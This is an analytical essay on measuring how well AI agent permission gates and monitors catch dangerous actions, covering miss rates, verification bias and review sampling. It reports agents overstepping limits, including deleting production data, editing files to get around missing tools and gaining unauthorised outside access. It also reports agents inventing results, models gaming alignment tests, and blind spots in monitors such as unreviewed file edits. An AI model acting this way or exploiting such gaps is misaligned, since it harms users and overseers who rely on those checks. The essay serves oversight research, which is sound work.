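The 81% comes from an outside stress test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 requests for work such as cleaning up after a software deployment. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open exactly what the agent could touch, how far the damage could spread or how risky the work was. The agents took 253 actions that changed something. The published percentages imply that 142 of these were dangerous and that auto mode let 115 of them through. The classifier did not check 51 of the 115, because they were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. It checked the other 64 and allowed them.

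The classifier also blocked 22 of the 69 harmless actions it saw, or 32%, compared with 30% of the dangerous ones. Its verdicts on these requests therefore gave almost no information about whether an action was dangerous. This seems to me the most worrying result in the test, more so than the 81%, though it fits Anthropic's findings about its own misses, where the classifier usually identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to.

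Auto mode exempts edits inside the project from its classifier, so a better classifier would not have caught the 51 file edits. When the usual command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same effect by editing a file directly, and on clean-up tasks auto mode missed 93% of dangerous actions. Anthropic exempts these edits because users can review them through version control, but that helps only if somebody looks before the edit takes effect. The exemption remained in the later version of auto mode used by *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which proposes a different approval system for coding agents.

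Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and 17% to the difference in workload. They describe the 17% as a rate on production traffic, but it comes from the 52 selected cases.

### How Anthropic chose the 52 real cases

A miss rate of 17% is about 9 cases out of 52. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. That interval accounts only for chance, not for how the cases were selected.

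Each case came from a session in which an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody recognised. If the classifier also tends to overlook such actions, its true miss rate is higher than the measured one. Suppose that for every 52 recognised cases there are 20 that nobody noticed, and the classifier misses 12 of those. Together with the 9 recognised cases it misses, that makes 21 in 72, or 29%. The measured rate could also be too high, since people may have flagged some actions later because they were hard to spot at the time.

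Anthropic also used the 52 cases to design the gate. Its engineers tuned the fast filter on them and kept the agent's prose out of the classifier's input partly because including it lowered performance on this set. A gate usually does somewhat worse on cases that weren't used to design it. But the test used an early version of auto mode, before the changes that followed Apollo's attacks, so the current miss rate on such cases could well be lower.

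### Commands planted in front of people

In the study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic knew that every planted command was dangerous, so it could count misses without waiting for any outcome. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it. Testers knew that they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Anthropic's figures give the following table:

| | Testers refused | Testers approved | Total |
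|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The 247 commands on which they agreed don't help determine which is better. Auto mode was right on 800 of the 806 on which they disagreed. If both had checked every command, together they would have caught 943, only 6 more than auto mode alone.

This is strong evidence that the gate does better than people who click through requests while trying to finish something else. It is weaker evidence about careful reviewers, or about people protecting their own work, since the testers used an environment built for the study. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", so auto mode's 89% catch rate doesn't conflict with the poor results on ambiguous requests. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it planted. If it repeated only 20 across the sessions, the 89% would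 depend on how the gate treats those 20, and the margin of error would be much wider than the 2 percentage points that 1,053 separate commands would give.

### Comparing flagged sessions

Planted commands can't show how much harm happens in real use, so Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of these sessions, 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of the auto mode ones contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that the model rated 7 or higher, such as deleting rows from a production database.

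These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and that could account for the whole difference. Suppose each mode has a million sessions, and the safety systems flag every session that contains serious unrequested harm. If each mode has 630 such sessions, and the systems flag 10,000 manual sessions and 26,250 auto mode sessions in total, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, although auto mode is no safer. The systems might flag more harmless auto mode sessions if those sessions run longer and so have more chances to trigger a false alarm. Selection could also hide part of auto mode's benefit. If the systems flag only 5,000 auto mode sessions, 2.4% is 120 harmful sessions, compared with 630 in manual mode, so auto mode is about five times safer.

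Anthropic reports that the gap held at every level of severity. This doesn't rule out the first explanation, because extra harmless sessions would lower the rate at every level.

Users had also chosen their own mode. Those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on live systems, where serious harm is easier to cause and Anthropic recommends manual review. Assigning the mode at random and grading a random sample of all sessions would remove both problems. An analyst could make a rougher comparison using all new users' sessions from just before and just after the default changed on 14 August.

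### Verification bias

In medical research, verification bias is the error that comes from checking mainly the cases a test has flagged. If doctors take biopsies mostly from patients whose scans look suspicious, they find few of the cancers that the scans missed, so the scans seem to miss almost nothing.

Suppose the harm from allowed actions in the running example is hidden, like a leaked key that nobody has used yet, so only a reviewer can find it. Reviewers check all 4,000 blocked actions and 1% of the allowed ones. They find 900 harmful actions in the first group and, on average, 1 in the second. Adding these counts without weighting them gives a recall of 900 out of 901, or 99.9%. But each allowed action they checked represents 100, so the correct estimate is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%.

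OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but this figure is open to the same bias. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, which examines monitors that review agents' work inside AI companies after the actions have run, points out that the result means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

Auto mode blocked 137 of the 143 planted commands that testers refused, or 96%. Testing on those 143 alone would put its miss rate at 4%, but it missed 11% of the full set of planted commands.

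Comparing two imperfect reviewers doesn't fully solve the problem. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Applied to the planted commands, the same formula gives

937 × 143 / 137 ≈ 978

dangerous commands in total, which implies that auto mode missed 41. It really missed 116. The formula assumes that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, but the testers and the classifier tended to overlook the same commands.

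GovAI also objects that a miss rate may cover only part of the detection process. Anthropic reports how often its offline monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks get past later filters and reach a human reviewer. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' work, the monitor flags 95% of the attacks in that work, 80% of the flagged attacks reach a reviewer, and the reviewer recognises 90% of those. The company catches 62% of all attacks, although its monitor misses only 5% of the attacks it checks. GovAI recommends publishing the figure for each stage, along with the delay before detection.

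### Which allowed actions to review

In the running example, about one in 10,000 allowed actions is a miss, so a reviewer who picks actions at random has to read about 100,000 to find ten misses. Sampling from the actions the monitor scores highest can reduce this work. If 80 of the 100 misses are in the top-scoring 1% of allowed actions, a reviewer who samples only from those 9,960 actions finds about one miss in every 125 and needs about 1,250 reviews to find ten.

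Auto mode's published results suggest that such concentration is realistic, if less extreme. The fast filter flags about 8% of ordinary actions that the second stage then clears. Among the real cases, actions handled this way account for 10.4 of the 17 percentage points of misses, or about 61%. If the same proportions held in the running example, finding ten misses would take about 13,000 reviews.

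The misses that the score ranks lowest remain very hard to find. In the example, 20 of them are scattered among the other 986,040 actions, one in every 49,000. A reviewer who reads 10,000 of these at random has an 82% chance of finding none. If the reviewer finds one, it counts as about 99 misses, and the estimated total rises from 80 to 179. Reviewing only the top 1% gives a much steadier estimate, but it would stay at 80 even if there were a thousand misses further down.

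This matters most for catastrophes, because an action that the monitor scores as dangerous probably won't be allowed. The dangerous actions that get through will tend to be those the monitor doesn't recognise as dangerous at all. An operator could choose some actions for review by other criteria, such as irreversibility or a high score from a differently built monitor. It should still review a random sample of the rest, recording each action's probability of being selected, in case every score is wrong.

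### When a test finds no misses

Finding no misses in a test doesn't mean that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A hundred trials without a miss therefore leave an upper limit of about 3% on the miss rate, and a thousand leave a limit of about 0.3%. Showing that a gate misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous actions takes 30,000 trials without a miss. Each trial has to be a dangerous action, so uneventful ordinary actions don't count, however many there are.

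In the running example, a reviewer who finds nothing harmful in 10,000 of the low-scoring actions can conclude that at most about 3 in 10,000 are harmful. That still allows up to 296 misses among all 986,040. With the 80 misses in the top 1%, the gate could have missed 376 harmful actions in total, which would put its recall at 71%. After more than 11,000 reviews, the reviewer can report that recall is between 71% and 92%.

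The trials also have to be independent. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against any of three Claude models running auto mode. The rule gives an upper limit of 0.4%. But the 720 attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios. If the ten runs of a scenario always turn out alike, there were only 72 independent trials, and the limit is about 4%.

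The zero is also weak evidence about the gate. With the permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, or less than one success in 720 attempts, so a gate that did nothing could easily have scored zero too. The same scenarios are more informative about OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, where about 137 of 720 attacks succeeded with full access and 42 with automatic review. Codex's sandbox may account for some of that reduction.

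Searches for past incidents face the same difficulty. In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic came across that set while preparing material for an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

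The number of transcripts covered is reassuring, but finding four known incidents tests the search only weakly. The approximation fails for such a small n, and the exact limit on the miss rate p, found by solving (1 − p)⁴ = 5%, is 53%. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so they may have been unusually alike.

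### Running the same task with and without a guard

A miss rate doesn't measure any problems a guard causes, such as making the agent abandon legitimate work. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) measured both by running the same tasks with and without a guard. The guard is a set of 15 detailed rules derived from 461 records of coding agents going wrong. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each of 100 new tasks three times with the rules and three times without, each time in a fresh, isolated copy of the same software project.

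Without the guard, 207 of the 300 runs included abnormal behaviour, such as unsafe commands, changes outside the task or invented results. With it, 80 did. Three reviewers also judged what effect the guard had in each of its 300 runs:

| Effect of the guard | Runs |
|---|---|
| Safer, with no legitimate work lost | 100 |
| Safer, but some legitimate work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Legitimate work lost, no safer | 25 |
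| Less safe | 7 |

The guard made 129 runs safer and had adverse effects in 32, only 7 of which became less safe. The share of runs that succeeded in every respect rose from 22% to 35%.

Each task was run both with and without the guard, so neither condition had easier tasks. In 56 of the 100 tasks, abnormal behaviour appeared in both conditions or in neither. It appeared only without the guard in 41 tasks and only with it in 3. There was no placebo like the one Canale and Soulis used. Agents also vary from run to run, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce a split of 41 to 3.

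The reviewers could see which runs had the guard, which may have influenced their judgements. Every task contained a planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. Such problems are rarer in ordinary work, so the guard would have fewer chances to help, and the balance between 129 and 32 could be quite different. AgentGuard only gives the agent instructions, which the agent can ignore, so the results don't carry over directly to a gate that blocks actions.

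The design carries over, because an operator could run each task in an isolated copy of its environment, once with the gate on and once with it off. The runs with the gate off would show the outcomes it normally prevents, although these would be only as realistic as the copy.

### Would the tests detect a higher risk?

A good test result is weak evidence of safety if a much worse system would probably have achieved it too. Suppose a low-risk system has a 95% chance of passing a set of tests and a high-risk one has an 80% chance. If an evaluator initially thinks a system is equally likely to be either, a pass should make them only 54% confident that it is low-risk.

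Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, and describes tests of its monitoring as part of the case. METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI models, assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

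The reviewers did a relatively lightweight review and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. If the reviewers are right about why the risk is low, the risk could rise as models become more capable, even if the monitors' test results stay the same.

This difficulty extends beyond one company. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the models to game them. Anthropic lists a related limitation in its report, that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

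An operator can check part of this by giving the same tests to a deliberately weakened monitor. If the weakened monitor scores about as well, the tests can't detect that kind of deterioration. Small test sets often fail to detect such deterioration. Auto mode missed 9 of 52 real overeager actions, and a monitor with a true miss rate of 25% would have about a one in eight chance of doing at least as well on a test of that size.
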